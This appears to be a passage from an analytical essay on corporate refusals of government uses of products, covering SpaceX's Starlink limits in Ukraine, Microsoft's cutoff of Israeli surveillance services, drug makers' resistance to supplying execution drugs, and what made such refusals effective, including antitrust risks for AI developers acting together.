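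The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected the account. The refusal delayed such attacks only until October 29, when Ukrainian sea drones struck at the fleet in Sevastopol. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink as a weapon and had taken steps to stop it from controlling drones.

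In the fall of 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it couldn't keep paying for much of Ukraine's Starlink service. The Pentagon settled that complaint by buying Starlink for Ukraine, which it confirmed in June 2023. Payment alone would not have removed the limits on use, but according to the New York Times, the Pentagon's deal for 400 to 500 new terminals also let it decide where they worked. Because the US government could buy this control, it did not need to compel SpaceX or exclude it.

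Microsoft could also shut off its services, but it learned from journalists how they were being used. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had reviewed its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The review supported parts of the reporting. On September 25 Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

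Israel isn't known to have retaliated, and an Israeli official said that the decision hadn't harmed the military's capabilities. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data in early August, within days of the first report, and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped providing services for the surveillance but kept its other work with the Israeli military. There is no evidence that its refusal ended the surveillance.

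The case also shows a weakness in relying on a developer to police a model on its own servers. Microsoft hosted the system but didn't know what was in it, partly because customers pay for privacy. A developer that promises a military customer the same privacy may be able to stop a forbidden use but have no way to detect it.

### Drug makers and executions

Drug companies have resisted a lawful government use of their products, executions, for longer than any AI developer has resisted one, and they had to do it without controlling the drugs after delivery. Most American executions use drugs that hospitals also need. In 2011 Hospira, the only US maker of the anesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped making it after Italy, where the company planned to produce it, demanded a guarantee that none would reach executioners. Later that year the European Union restricted exports of such drugs. The Danish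 company Lundbeck began selling its sedative pentobarbital through a single pharmacy and made buyers promise not to pass it to prisons. Pfizer adopted similar rules in 2016, and by then more than 20 companies had done so.

These companies had to rely on distributors to enforce their limits, much as a developer relies on a prime contractor. When the limits failed, they went to court, with mixed results:

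- In Arkansas in 2017, the distributor McKesson said that the state had bought a Pfizer drug without disclosing its purpose and then kept it after receiving a refund. A judge blocked its use, but the state's supreme court lifted the order, and Arkansas executed four men in eight days.
- In Nevada in 2018, Alvogen persuaded a judge to block the use of its sedative hours before Scott Dozier's execution. Nevada never carried it out.
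- In Nebraska a month later, Fresenius Kabi asked a federal judge to stop an execution with drugs that it believed it had made. The judge refused, and the execution went ahead.

The companies did best where a judge accepted early on that the state had obtained the drug by deception. A developer could try a similar argument if an agency hid its intended use to get the developer's model through a reseller. The developer would have a much weaker case if its contract allowed "any lawful use", since the buyer would not need to hide a lawful use.

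Some states turned to small pharmacies that mix drugs to order for their execution drugs, and about a dozen passed laws hiding suppliers' identities. Like indemnification, this secrecy protected suppliers from a consequence of taking part. It attracted pharmacies whose main worry was publicity, but it didn't address a company's objection to the killing itself. Other states changed the method of execution. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025.

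Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, although they had been falling since 1999, partly for other reasons. In 2025, states carried out more than 40, the most in over a decade. The drug makers delayed many executions and made them harder to arrange, but they couldn't make governments end a practice that the law allowed and officials wanted.

### What made a refusal effective

These are only the few cases that became public. Companies that quietly decline to bid, or that object in private and then give in, usually leave no record. The products and governments also differ so much that comparing the cases can suggest causes but can't prove them.

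| Refusal | Few substitutes? | Control after delivery? | Other suppliers refused? | Public support? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | No | Not tested | No | Mostly its own employees | Others took over |
| SpaceX, 2022–23 | Yes | Yes | No | Divided | Limits worked until the Pentagon bought control of some terminals |
| Microsoft, 2025 | No | Yes | No | Staff and campaigners | Unit lost services but had reportedly moved its data |
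| Drug makers, from 2011 | Yes, at first | Only through distributors | Yes, more than 20 | Divided | Delays, then other drugs and methods |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Partly | No | No | Many groups in court | Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months |

Whether the customer had a substitute seems to have mattered most. SpaceX was able to stop one attack because Ukraine had no other network that could guide the drones that night. Microsoft could also cut off its service, but its customer could move the data elsewhere. Suppliers that kept control after delivery could refuse faster, but how long a refusal lasted depended on how scarce substitutes were.

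Public support didn't stop any of these governments from finding another supplier. But employees' objections led Google to leave Maven, and the groups that backed Anthropic in court helped show Lin that the government's measures were discouraging public debate.

Only the drug makers made a product scarce by refusing one after another. AI developers could in theory do the same. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to hold to Anthropic's two limits, but both companies still signed agreements with the Department.

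A formal pact among developers would also carry legal risk. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that a group of Washington lawyers had run an illegal boycott when they together stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The Court ruled this way even though the customer was a government and the lawyers said that better pay would improve their clients' defense. Developers who refused together over safety, without demanding money, would have a stronger case than the lawyers did. But they compete for the same contracts, and a prosecutor could argue that antitrust law forbids them to agree on terms of sale. Each company would be safer deciding alone, as the drug makers mostly did, but would have to accept that a rival might take the contract.
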